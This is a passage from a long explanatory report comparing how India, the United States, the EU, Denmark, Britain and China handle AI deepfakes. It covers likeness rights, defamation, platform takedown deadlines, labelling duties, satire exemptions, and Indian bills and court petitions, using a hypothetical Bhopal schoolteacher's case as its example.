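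But she needed a Delhi lawyer and a list of web addresses. Another plaintiff, who sued over intimate images in 2023, asked the Delhi High Court to order 32 internet providers to block 28 websites. Few students could prepare such a case, and it would do nothing about the WhatsApp groups.

### The schoolteacher's year

The teacher in Bhopal should first save the video, the messages around it and the names of the groups, and keep her phone intact. The table lists what she can do next. The deadlines come from the IT Rules and the code of criminal procedure, and the costs are rough estimates.

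| Step | Time allowed | Cost to her | Where it may stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | 2 hours | Nothing | A moderator cannot tell whether the confession is real |
| Appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee | 30 days, as a target | Nothing | The committee finds the appeal outside its remit |
| Police report | Up to 14 days for a preliminary inquiry; news of progress within 90 days of registration | Nothing | The officer treats the case as defamation only |
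| Complaint to a magistrate | No fixed limit | A local lawyer, or legal aid | She cannot name the accused |
| Civil suit in Bhopal | Days or weeks for an interim order, often years for a trial | A court fee and a lawyer, or legal aid | She cannot identify or serve the uploader |

She should report forgery as well as defamation to the police, so that they can investigate. If the officer refuses to register a case, she can write to the superintendent of police and then ask a magistrate to order an investigation. She should also ask the police in writing to have the platform preserve the account's records.

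The Legal Services Authorities Act, 1987 entitles women with an arguable case to free legal services, whatever their income. This removes much of the cost, which might otherwise be tens of thousands of rupees for a modest local case. However, a legal aid lawyer in a district court may never have handled a deepfake case.

If things go well, the platform removes the public post the same day, a group administrator deletes the clip and police trace a colleague's phone within a few months. She could then pursue him in criminal court, but because of the trial backlog, she should not count on a verdict within a year or two. If things go badly, the portal forwards her complaint to a station where nobody is trained to pursue it, and the platform's records expire after six months. Either way, the one-year limit for a libel suit keeps running. If police have not named anyone by the eleventh month, she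 should sue a placeholder defendant and ask the court to order disclosure, though this may not meet the deadline.

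## How do other countries deal with the same problem?

Several countries have passed statutes on parts of the problem that India leaves to older offences and to judges, though none covers all of it. The European Union's rules on AI labels and platforms apply in every member state, but each state keeps its own laws on defamation and likeness. The Denmark column describes a bill, and the British entries on libel cover only England and Wales.

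| | India | United States | European Union | Denmark (bill) | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a right over their likeness? | Judges disagree: celebrities or everyone | Varies by state; everyone in Tennessee | No EU-wide right | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Nobody; celebrities use passing off | Everyone |
| Must the fake harm reputation? | For defamation | For defamation | Not for labelling rules | No | Seriously, for defamation; not for sexual fakes | Not for image or voice claims |
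| Who can be liable? | Uploaders; platforms without safe harbour; some toolmakers | Uploaders; platforms, mainly over intimate images; some toolmakers | AI companies and professional users, for labels; platforms after notice | Whoever shares it; platforms after notice | Makers and sharers of sexual fakes; publishers of libels; platforms | Makers, sharers, AI companies and platforms |
| How fast must platforms act? | 2 hours after a victim's complaint; 3 after an order | 48 hours, for intimate images only | Promptly, with no fixed limit | As in the EU | Promptly; 48-hour steps in one libel defence | Promptly |
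| Are labels compulsory? | Yes, for realistic sound and images | No federal rule | Yes | Yes, under EU law | No | Yes, including text |
| How does the law protect satire? | Judge-made exceptions | The Constitution | A lighter label | An exception, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | A defence of honest opinion in libel | No express exception |

### Rights over a face or voice

India is the only country in the table where judges are the main source of a likeness right. American judges also created one in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a dispute over baseball cards in which a federal appeals court held that a player could sell exclusive rights to his picture. But many state legislatures have since put the right into statutes.

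Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, likeness and voice, including simulations of their voice. It applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it, even if the fake isn't used to sell anything. A teacher in Nashville could therefore use the Act against a fabricated confession, while the teacher in Bhopal would depend on a judge preferring Justice Kaurav's view of personality rights to Justice Chagla's. No court appears to have decided a case about an AI clone under the Act.

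China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids people to forge someone's likeness with information technology and gives voices similar protection. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied it in the case of a voice-over artist surnamed Yin, who was not a celebrity. She had found her cloned voice in online videos, after a company that owned recordings of her passed them to a software developer. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to clone the speaker's voice, and it awarded her 250,000 yuan. In India, the Bombay High Court has granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order on a similar complaint, but no award has been reported.

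The United Kingdom has no legal right to one's likeness, so celebrities there have to prove deception. In *Fenty v. Arcadia* (2015), the singer Rihanna stopped Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only because the court accepted that buyers would probably think she had approved it. Justice Kaurav's remark in Abhishek Sharma's case, that fans do not always assume a player endorses a T-shirt, brings Indian law slightly closer to the English position.

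Denmark proposes to add a likeness right to its copyright statute. Section 73a of the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which the Danish government notified to the European Union, would prohibit sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics without that person's consent. The right would last until fifty years after the person's death and would cover foreigners as well as Danes, so an Indian actor could use it against a fake circulating in Denmark. In India, the family of the late actor Sushant Singh Rajput has no comparable right.

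Denmark's draft bill gave a start date of 1 July 2026, but the bill did not reach parliament until 8 October, when the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced it. She hoped it would take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament does not appear to have passed it yet.

Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains that under the Danish bill, a court could order the removal of any unlawful imitation, and a performer could also claim compensation for an imitated performance. An ordinary person would need some other law to claim damages. The bill provides no criminal penalty.

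American senators have proposed the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person, famous or not, a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). It would leave Tennessee's law in place. A licence would have to be in writing and could last no more than ten years during the person's life, which would protect young performers from signing away their voices permanently (Free Speech Coalition, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*).

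A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but the House committee had not yet considered its version. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### When reputation is not the point

English libel law is harder on claimants than India's. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires them to show that a publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, whereas Indian courts presume some harm. The teacher would easily meet this test, because parents who believe the confession will want her dismissed. Claims over many of the jokes and fan edits in Indian celebrity suits would fail, however, and a judge could reject them without deciding whether each was satire.

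American public figures who sue for libel must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. That is easy to prove against someone who fabricated the evidence himself. Getting an injunction is harder, because American courts regard an order that stops speech before trial as a prior restraint and almost never grant one for libel. An American actor in Akshay Kumar's position could not expect the ex parte injunction that Kumar won.

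Sexual fakes can injure people even when nobody believes they are real. In England, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023, makes it a crime to share without consent an image that shows "or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. That wording covers fakes, whereas section 66E of India's IT Act may not cover a body generated by software. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime in England to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. In India, a student who makes a fake nude of an adult classmate and keeps it on his phone may have committed no offence, because the obscenity sections apply only if he publishes or transmits it.

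English courts punish this conduct. In April 2025 a judge in Chelmsford jailed Brandon Tyler for five years after he posted sexual deepfakes of about twenty women he knew to a pornographic forum. The charges included harassment, which helps explain the length of the sentence.

In Australia, the online safety regulator can sue uploaders, which spares victims the cost and publicity of suing them. It sued Antonio Rotondo for posting deepfake pornography of prominent Australian women, and in September 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay a penalty of A$343,500. India has no equivalent regulator, so victims can only bring a civil case or go to the police or a magistrate.

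Few countries punish impersonation that is neither sexual nor fraudulent. European IP Helpdesk's *Denmark’s proposed copyright rules* (2026) notes that France has amended its Criminal Code to address AI-generated images and voices. In France, it is an offence to share such material depicting a person without their consent, unless it is obviously artificial or labelled as artificial. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two for sharing it online.

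The French offence would fit the teacher's case better than anything in the BNS, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that the maker meant to harm her reputation, or settle whether a wholly synthetic video is a "false electronic record". Police would still have to find the uploader. The offence would cover Nandan's AI film only if the makers had hidden that it was made with AI.

Denmark already punishes improper impersonation with up to six months in prison. According to its draft act, the offence can cover a video edited to make someone appear to say something they didn't. Victims normally have to prosecute the case themselves, as they would with a defamation complaint in India. Denmark can still jail people for up to two years for serious defamation, while England abolished criminal libel in 2010.

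### Platforms and toolmakers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American platforms far more protection than section 79 of India's IT Act. The American law forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. A federal appeals court held that he could not sue the company even though it knew about the posts.

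In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court refused to make the review site Yelp remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. An Indian platform that ignored a court order to remove content would risk losing its safe harbour.

Section 230 does not protect platforms against intellectual property claims, but American courts disagree about whether state publicity rights count as intellectual property. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided in 2021 that they do, and let Karen Hepp, a television news anchor, pursue her claim against Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. In India, the advantage for celebrities of framing a complaint as an intellectual property claim is a faster hearing.

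The European Union's Digital Services Act falls between the American and Indian approaches. A platform that receives a precise notice counts as knowing about the material if a diligent operator could see that it is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The platform must then remove it promptly or risk liability. In India, a private complaint does not have that effect under *Shreya Singhal*.

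The European rule works badly for the teacher's video because a moderator cannot easily tell whether an accusation is defamatory. The Danish bill would help by making consent the main question. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the draft is meant to provide a legal basis for using the European removal procedures against unauthorised imitations. The Danish Ministry of Culture says regulators could fine platforms that ignored notices, but platforms would have to block the material only in Denmark.

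In December 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that some platforms are responsible for personal data in the posts they publish, even before anyone complains. In *Russmedia*, someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was responsible for her personal data, should have checked the advertiser's identity before publishing such sensitive material, and could not use its hosting protection to avoid that duty.

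India's nearest equivalent is platforms' duty to block deceptive fakes before users share them, but that rule does not require platforms to know who their advertisers are. Checking advertisers' identities would probably do more against Ankur Warikoo's impersonators than a label. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on advertising practices that may spread impersonation scams, Newsroom America reported.

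Defamation claims against AI companies have had mixed results in the United States. Section 230 shields online services only from liability for information that someone else provided, so it may not protect a company whose chatbot composed the false statement. Ordinary libel law has more often been the obstacle. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement in a summary for a journalist. The journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

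Meta settled a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025. No American court appears to have awarded damages for libel generated by a chatbot, but a business that has had contracts cancelled, such as Wolf River Electric, has better evidence of loss than Walters did.

Legislators have also begun to regulate the tools used to make deepfakes. The ELVIS Act makes a company liable if the main purpose of its software is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. It probably doesn't cover general voice cloners. The European Union now prohibits AI systems designed to generate intimate images without consent, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation. The grace period for that ban ended on 2 December 2026.

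Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, despises the apps but thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. No Indian statute directly targets the makers of such tools.

All these legal systems have had to deal with Grok's undressing of women in images. British and European regulators opened investigations into X in January 2026. American victims sued xAI, and police arrested several users for making child abuse images with the chatbot. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on Techdirt that xAI also sued one of its users. India's IT ministry acted as early as any of these regulators when it threatened X's safe harbour in its letter.

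### Two hours or forty-eight

India has by far the shortest removal deadline in the table. The closest American equivalent is in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part took effect immediately and covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", according to Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*. In 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Act, after pleading guilty to publishing sexual deepfakes, among other offences.

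Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of (FTC (2026)). The rule covers messaging services and games as well as social networks, but not email or broadband providers. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would impose a 48-hour limit too.

An Indian platform has two hours to act, compared with 48 for an American one, and its duty also covers impersonation that involves no nudity. An American platform could leave the teacher's video up indefinitely. A 48-hour limit might produce fewer mistakes than a two-hour limit for political videos, but the American statute doesn't cover them, so it provides no evidence on this.

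The American rule has a more credible penalty than India's. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to Take It Down* says a single complaint can prove a breach if it shows that the platform received a valid request and left the image up. The FTC also runs a website for complaints about platforms. In India, a late platform risks losing a defence that it may need in a later case, and the home ministry has never acted against a late platform.

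It is too early to say which approach removes more images. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026 but does not appear to have announced a penalty. Victims cannot sue platforms under the Act, so the law's effect depends on how many cases the agency brings. Neither government has published how often platforms meet the deadline.

The American statute also imposes a firmer duty to remove identical copies. In India, a victim who complains without a court order has to rely mainly on the Delhi High Court's ruling for Mrs X and on the government's 2025 procedure.

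### Who has to label a fake?

India's labelling rules are closer to China's than to Europe's. Under China's measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, AI services must put a visible or audible label on realistic synthetic content and embed hidden data in the file. People who post such content must declare it, and platforms must check the hidden data. India adopted similar duties five months later, but China's also apply to text.

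China has a more sensible answer to unreliable detection. If a platform finds the hidden mark, it labels the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares the post AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If only the platform's own tools indicate that the post is AI-generated, it is labelled as suspected. Automated flags can be wrong, and labelling genuine footage as suspected does less damage than labelling it as synthetic.

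A user in China may also ask an AI service for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. India forbids services to offer that option. India's rule is stricter as written, but the Chinese record could lead an investigator to the person who requested the file.

There is little evidence of how well these approaches work. In June 2025 China's internet regulator reported that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 960,000 items and dealt with over 3,500 AI products. That was before the labelling measures took effect, and the count includes material the state considers harmful for reasons other than impersonation.

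In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires the person or firm that uses a system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Both duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension did not cover people who publish deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

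The disclosure duty does not apply to someone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. It would cover an advertising agency, but usually not a parent or colleague who fakes a confession out of spite. India requires large social networks to ask every uploader whether their content is AI-generated, though a malicious uploader can lie.

### Satire and the uploader's reply

American judges protect political deepfakes more than any Indian court has. California passed two laws against deceptive election content in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate. He and others sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. California had exempted parody that carried a label,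 but the judge did not accept that the state could require parodists to label their work. The Election Commission of India asks parties for the same kind of label.

The Danish bill exempts satire, caricature and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The explanatory notes include reputation among those interests. A joke about a politician's diction would normally be exempt, but a fake confession would not. This is a better test than the "tarnishment" test in Anil Kapoor's case because it requires both falsehood and serious harm.

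The line is still uncertain. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and a member of parliament raised this with the minister (Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*). Stampe has conceded that the line will be hard to draw and expects the courts to draw it. She had seen a photograph of hers turned into a video and found it intrusive, even though a notice at the end called it satire.

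Indian uploaders have less chance to answer a complaint than uploaders elsewhere. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and let them appeal, first to the platform and then to an independent body. Under the NO FAKES bill, someone whose post was removed could file a counter-notice, and the platform would have to restore the post unless the complainant sued within fourteen days. Anyone who knowingly filed a false counter-notice would risk a penalty of at least $25,000. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, still calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship", and some senators who voted for it worried about lawful speech. Platforms would have a strong incentive to remove posts before checking the complaints, because they could face penalties of up to $750,000, according to Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES*.

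England has a quieter procedure that would suit the teacher's case. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives websites a defence against libel claims over users' posts. If a claimant complains and cannot identify the poster, the site must contact the poster within 48 hours to keep its defence. The poster then has five days to reply, and must give the site a name and postal address if he wants the video to stay up. If he refuses or does not reply, the site must remove the post within another 48 hours.

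Under this procedure, the moderator doesn't have to decide whether the confession is real. A parent with genuine footage could keep it online by giving his name, while a spiteful colleague would probably let the video be taken down. But a fake could stay up for about nine days, which is far too long when a clip can spread in an evening. India could combine the two ideas by hiding a disputed video within two hours and restoring it if the uploader identifies himself and stands by it.

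## What new law has been proposed, and who will decide on it?

Only Parliament or a state legislature can create a deepfake offence or give people a statutory right over their face and voice. MeitY can change platforms' duties by amending the IT Rules, and judges can sometimes fill a gap until legislators act. Members of Parliament, ministers and petitioners have taken up deepfakes since 2023, but so far only MeitY has changed the law.

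### Bills from individual members

A member of Parliament who is not a minister can introduce a private member's Bill, and the House rarely objects. The procedure is short. For one deepfake Bill, for example, the member asked for leave, the Speaker put the question and the House agreed (Lok Sabha, *The Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024*). Parliament has passed only fourteen private members' Bills since 1952, the last in 1970.

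| Proposal | What it would punish | Penalty | Limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mausam Noor's Bill, upper house | Sexual, violent, election-related or fraudulent deepfakes made without consent or a watermark | None in the clause that creates the offence | The deepfake must be meant to deceive | Introduced February 2025 |
| Shrikant Shinde's Bill, lower house | Much the same | Left to a task force and government rules | Only the listed aggravated cases | Introduced December 2025 |
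| Bill No. 16 of 2025, upper house | Harmful deepfakes, along with online harassment and threats | Up to one year in prison, or a fine of up to ₹1 lakh | Official approvals; a review committee to protect free speech | Introduced December 2025 |
| Baijayant Panda's Bill, lower house | Misuse of AI deepfakes | Not yet public | Not yet public | Listed August 2026, not introduced |

Noor's Bill is poorly drafted. As published in the official gazette, one clause lists situations in which the maker meant to humiliate someone with a sexual fake, meant to cause violence or interfere in an election, or used the fake in the course of fraud, false personation or identity theft. But the clause joins these situations with "and", so on a literal reading a prosecutor would have to prove all of them at once. It also uses the phrase "advanced technological false personation record", which the Bill does not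 define. That phrase, like most of the clause, appears in the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, a 2019 American bill that Congress never passed.

Noor's term in the upper house was due to end in April 2026, and a private member's Bill normally lapses when its sponsor leaves.

Shinde belongs to the Shiv Sena, a party in the governing coalition. Bar and Bench's *Private member Bill in Parliament proposes criminalisation of malicious deepfakes* reports that his Bill sets no prison term or fine. A task force would recommend penalties case by case, and the government would make rules. This invites a constitutional challenge, because Article 20 forbids a heavier penalty than the law allowed when the person committed the offence. The government could avoid this by fixing the maximum in rules beforehand, but Parliament normally decides how long people can go to prison. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation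 of Deepfake Bill (No. 193 of 2024)* lists the Bill as still under deliberation.

Neither Bill would help the schoolteacher in Bhopal much. Her fake confession is not sexual, does not threaten violence or an election, and does not defraud anyone of money. A prosecutor would have to treat it as false personation, and the existing offence of that kind requires cheating.

The other Bill introduced in December 2025 would amend the IT Act and might cover her. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Information Technology Act (No. 16 of 2025)*, it would penalise people who create or distribute harmful deepfakes and require platforms to offer a complaints process before anyone starts legal action. According to a second Digital Policy Alert entry, it would also create a committee to assess complaints and safeguard free speech.

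Under the IT Act, police can investigate without a magistrate's permission only if an offence carries at least three years in prison. The Bill sets a maximum of one year, so unless it changes that rule, the teacher would face the same obstacle as she does with defamation. For sexual fakes, one year is also much less than the five years that section 67A already allows.

Panda, a BJP member, had two Bills listed for 7 August 2026, one of them on deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). Adjournments that day prevented him from introducing them, Hindustan Times' *Children under 13 could be barred from making accounts on social media* (2026) reported. His next chance is the winter session, which starts on 21 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*. The lower house usually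 takes private members' business on Fridays, and the first Friday of that session is Christmas Day.

### A statutory right over one's likeness

No Bill to create a personality right appears to have reached either House. Shinde's proposal comes closest because it requires the consent of the person shown, but it would enforce that requirement mainly through criminal law. A victim who wanted compensation would still need to rely on one of the claims developed by judges. A useful statute would have to settle whether the right belongs to everyone, whether it survives death and whether the defendant must have made money, since High Court judges have disagreed on all three.

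The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, which Parliament has already passed, may help slightly. Its main duties begin in May 2027 under the government's timetable. A recognisable face or voice is personal data, so a company that clones one will often need consent. But the Act does not cover an individual's use of data for personal purposes, or data that people have made public themselves, which includes most film stars' photographs. The regulator can fine companies up to ₹250 crore, but victims receive none of the money.

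### What the government has promised

Ministers have been promising deepfake regulation since the Rashmika Mandanna video. In November 2023 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said new regulations would be ready within weeks. His ministry, MeitY, first issued advisories to platforms, then binding rules on synthetic content more than two years later.

The Digital India Act has made even less progress. In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, presented it as a replacement for the IT Act and asked whether platforms should have safe harbour at all. MeitY does not appear to have published a draft, so there are no proposed offences, penalties or exceptions to assess.

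In November 2025 the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out principles for AI policy and create no offences. The guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, and cited the IT Act and the BNS as existing means of dealing with deepfake impersonation. But they recommended looking for gaps and amending particular statutes, and recognised that the IT Act's definition of an intermediary fits AI systems badly. That is a sensible concession, since Indian courts are already having to decide whether a chatbot is an originator.

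Eleven months later Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework. On 8 October 2026 he promised a consultation paper within a month, with deepfakes as a major focus, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He said people were finding deepfakes harder to recognise and the industry had to take "primary responsibility" for the risks. But he also said that law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", which he did not explain in detail. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he also wanted to involve stakeholders.

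The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. New models are a reason to consult on AI safety in general, but a poor reason to delay a decision on fake confessions and nudes, which people could already make in 2023. Deepfake law might move faster as a separate Bill than as one chapter of a general AI framework.

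Parliamentary committees have pressed ministers to do more. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) went to both Houses on 30 March, and the government does not appear to have introduced a Bill since.

In August a parliamentary committee backed tighter rules on deepfakes and misinformation, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). It welcomed MeitY's draft amendments on labels, hidden data and platforms' checks. Those proposals closely match rules that had applied to platforms since February, so the committee seems to have endorsed a change that had already happened.

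The committee also asked the government to examine licensing for people who create AI content. Licensing would be a serious mistake, because someone who fakes a confession out of spite will not apply for a licence, while a satirist or a small news channel would need the state's permission to publish. A licensing rule would also be hard to justify under Article 19(2), which does not let the government restrict speech merely because of the tool used to make it.

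### Petitions in Delhi and Gujarat

Some petitioners have asked judges to fill the gap through public interest litigation, in which they sue on behalf of the public. The Supreme Court has made law this way before, in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), when it issued binding guidelines on sexual harassment at work that applied until Parliament passed a statute in 2013. Judges can use such cases to impose duties on institutions, but not to create crimes.

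Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in late 2023 for regulation of AI and deepfakes. The news anchor Rajat Sharma filed a similar petition in 2024, months before he sued over the doctored videos of himself. In November 2024 the government told the court that it had set up a nine-member committee on deepfakes. The court told the committee to hear the petitioners, study foreign rules and report within three months.

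In a status report in March 2025, MeitY passed on calls for compulsory AI labels and for better enforcement of existing law rather than new offences. It also asked for more time. The committee does not appear to have published a final report, and the High Court does not appear to have ruled on the petitions. The February 2026 rules made AI labels compulsory, so the petitions may still have had some influence.

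Vikas Vijay Nair petitioned the Gujarat High Court for a regulatory framework against deepfakes, particularly those of constitutional and statutory authorities. In April 2026 the court told Meta, Google, X, Reddit and Scribd to respond, according to Roy's *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*. It also directed X to join Sahyog, the government's takedown portal. On 14 August, X asked for that direction to be changed.

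Nair's emphasis on holders of high office is odd, because they are best able to get a fake removed, and police already act fastest for them. A framework built around their needs could easily be used to remove ridicule of them.

The central government asked the Supreme Court to take over the case, which *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings* (Jain, 2026) lists as *Union of India v. Vikas Vijay Nair*. In September, Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana stayed the Gujarat High Court proceedings and asked for replies to the transfer request by 5 October. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided on the transfer since then.

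The government's lawyer, Zoheb Hossain, argued that the Court had already halted similar proceedings in other High Courts. Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026) identifies these as the Karnataka and Bombay cases, which challenge the Sahyog portal. Like Nair's case, they concern whether X must use the portal. But Nair wants more deepfakes removed, while the comedian Kunal Kamra objects that officials can already remove too much. If the Supreme Court hears the cases together, it should consider whether India needs a deepfake law separately from whether the portal is legal.

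### Two petitions sent back to ministers

The same three judges had already declined to write rules themselves. On 11 August 2026 they disposed of a petition by the lawyer Narendra Kumar Goswami, who wanted an emergency system, under legal or judicial supervision, for removing specific links to threats of violence, home addresses, private details of children, intimate images and harmful deepfakes. Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Directs Union To Consider Plea Seeking Mechanism*, reports that he asked only for blocking within India.

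Goswami asked the judges what would happen if someone posted a woman's address with a rape threat at nine that evening. Under the present IT Rules, the platform would probably have 36 hours to act on her own complaint, so the post could lawfully stay up until nine in the morning two days later. A court or a senior official could cut that to three hours, but she would have to reach one of them that night. If the post were a deepfake of her, the limit would be two hours.

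The judges praised his account of the problem but said detection and prevention were matters for experts. They told the government and other stakeholders to consider the representation he had sent to three ministries in June and take any remedial measures required, according to IANS's *SC asks Centre to examine representation seeking safeguards against online threats* (2026). The quoted part of the order contains no deadline.

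Two days later they declined a petition for guidelines on how the central and state governments use AI, and asked the central government to consider that petitioner's representation too (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). That case concerned governments' own AI systems, not people who use AI to impersonate others. Both orders require ministers to consider a representation but not to act on it.

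The judges had good reason to be cautious, because they could not have designed a takedown system from one lawyer's petition, and any system they imposed would have affected users who were not in court. But given Goswami's point about timing, they should have set a deadline for the ministries to answer.

### A new offence or better policing?

The government has usually argued that existing law is enough, and in 2025 it again relied on offences already in the IT Act and the BNS, according to Biometric Update's *Indian lawmakers step up fight against deepfakes*. The Economic Times' *India's deepfake fix*, republished by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, makes this case most fully. It argues that India should focus on identifying wrongdoers, with platforms sharing information with police under procedural safeguards, and that strong enforcement would do more than deepfake-specific laws.

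The enforcement record supports much of this. A new offence would not help police find out who uploaded a video, and it would add to their backlog of cybercrime cases. Fake share tips and sexual deepfakes are already crimes. Victims of these crimes need trained investigators, and they need platforms to keep account records for longer. Parliament could provide for both without defining a deepfake.

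CyberPeace's *How Should Deepfakes Be Regulated in India?* takes the other side, presenting Shinde's Bill as a way for India to lead on responsible digital governance. Leadership is a weak reason to create a crime. A better one is that enforcement cannot help where police have no suitable offence to investigate, which may be true of the teacher's video and of a sexual deepfake of an adult that its maker never shares.

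A broad statute could do more damage than these gaps. In June 2025 Karnataka's state government drafted a Bill that would punish fake news, including edited audio or video that distorts facts, with up to seven years in prison. The Bill does not appear to have become law. Such a broad offence would have made it easier for police to hold someone in the case they opened over a fictional constable's resignation.

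Parliament could instead make it a crime to publish a realistic fake of someone, knowing it is false, if it is likely to cause that person serious harm. Obvious or clearly labelled satire would be exempt, and a separate clause would cover sexual fakes whether or not anyone believes them. If the offence carried a maximum sentence of three years under the IT Act, police could start investigating the teacher's report at once.

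Parliament could also stop party officials from filing reports on a minister's behalf. Under the BNS offence of cruelty to a wife, police can already act without a magistrate's permission only if the report comes from the victim, a close relative or, where there is none, certain public servants. Under a similar rule for deepfakes, the teacher could go straight to the police, while Piyush Goyal would have had to complain personally about the clip of himself.
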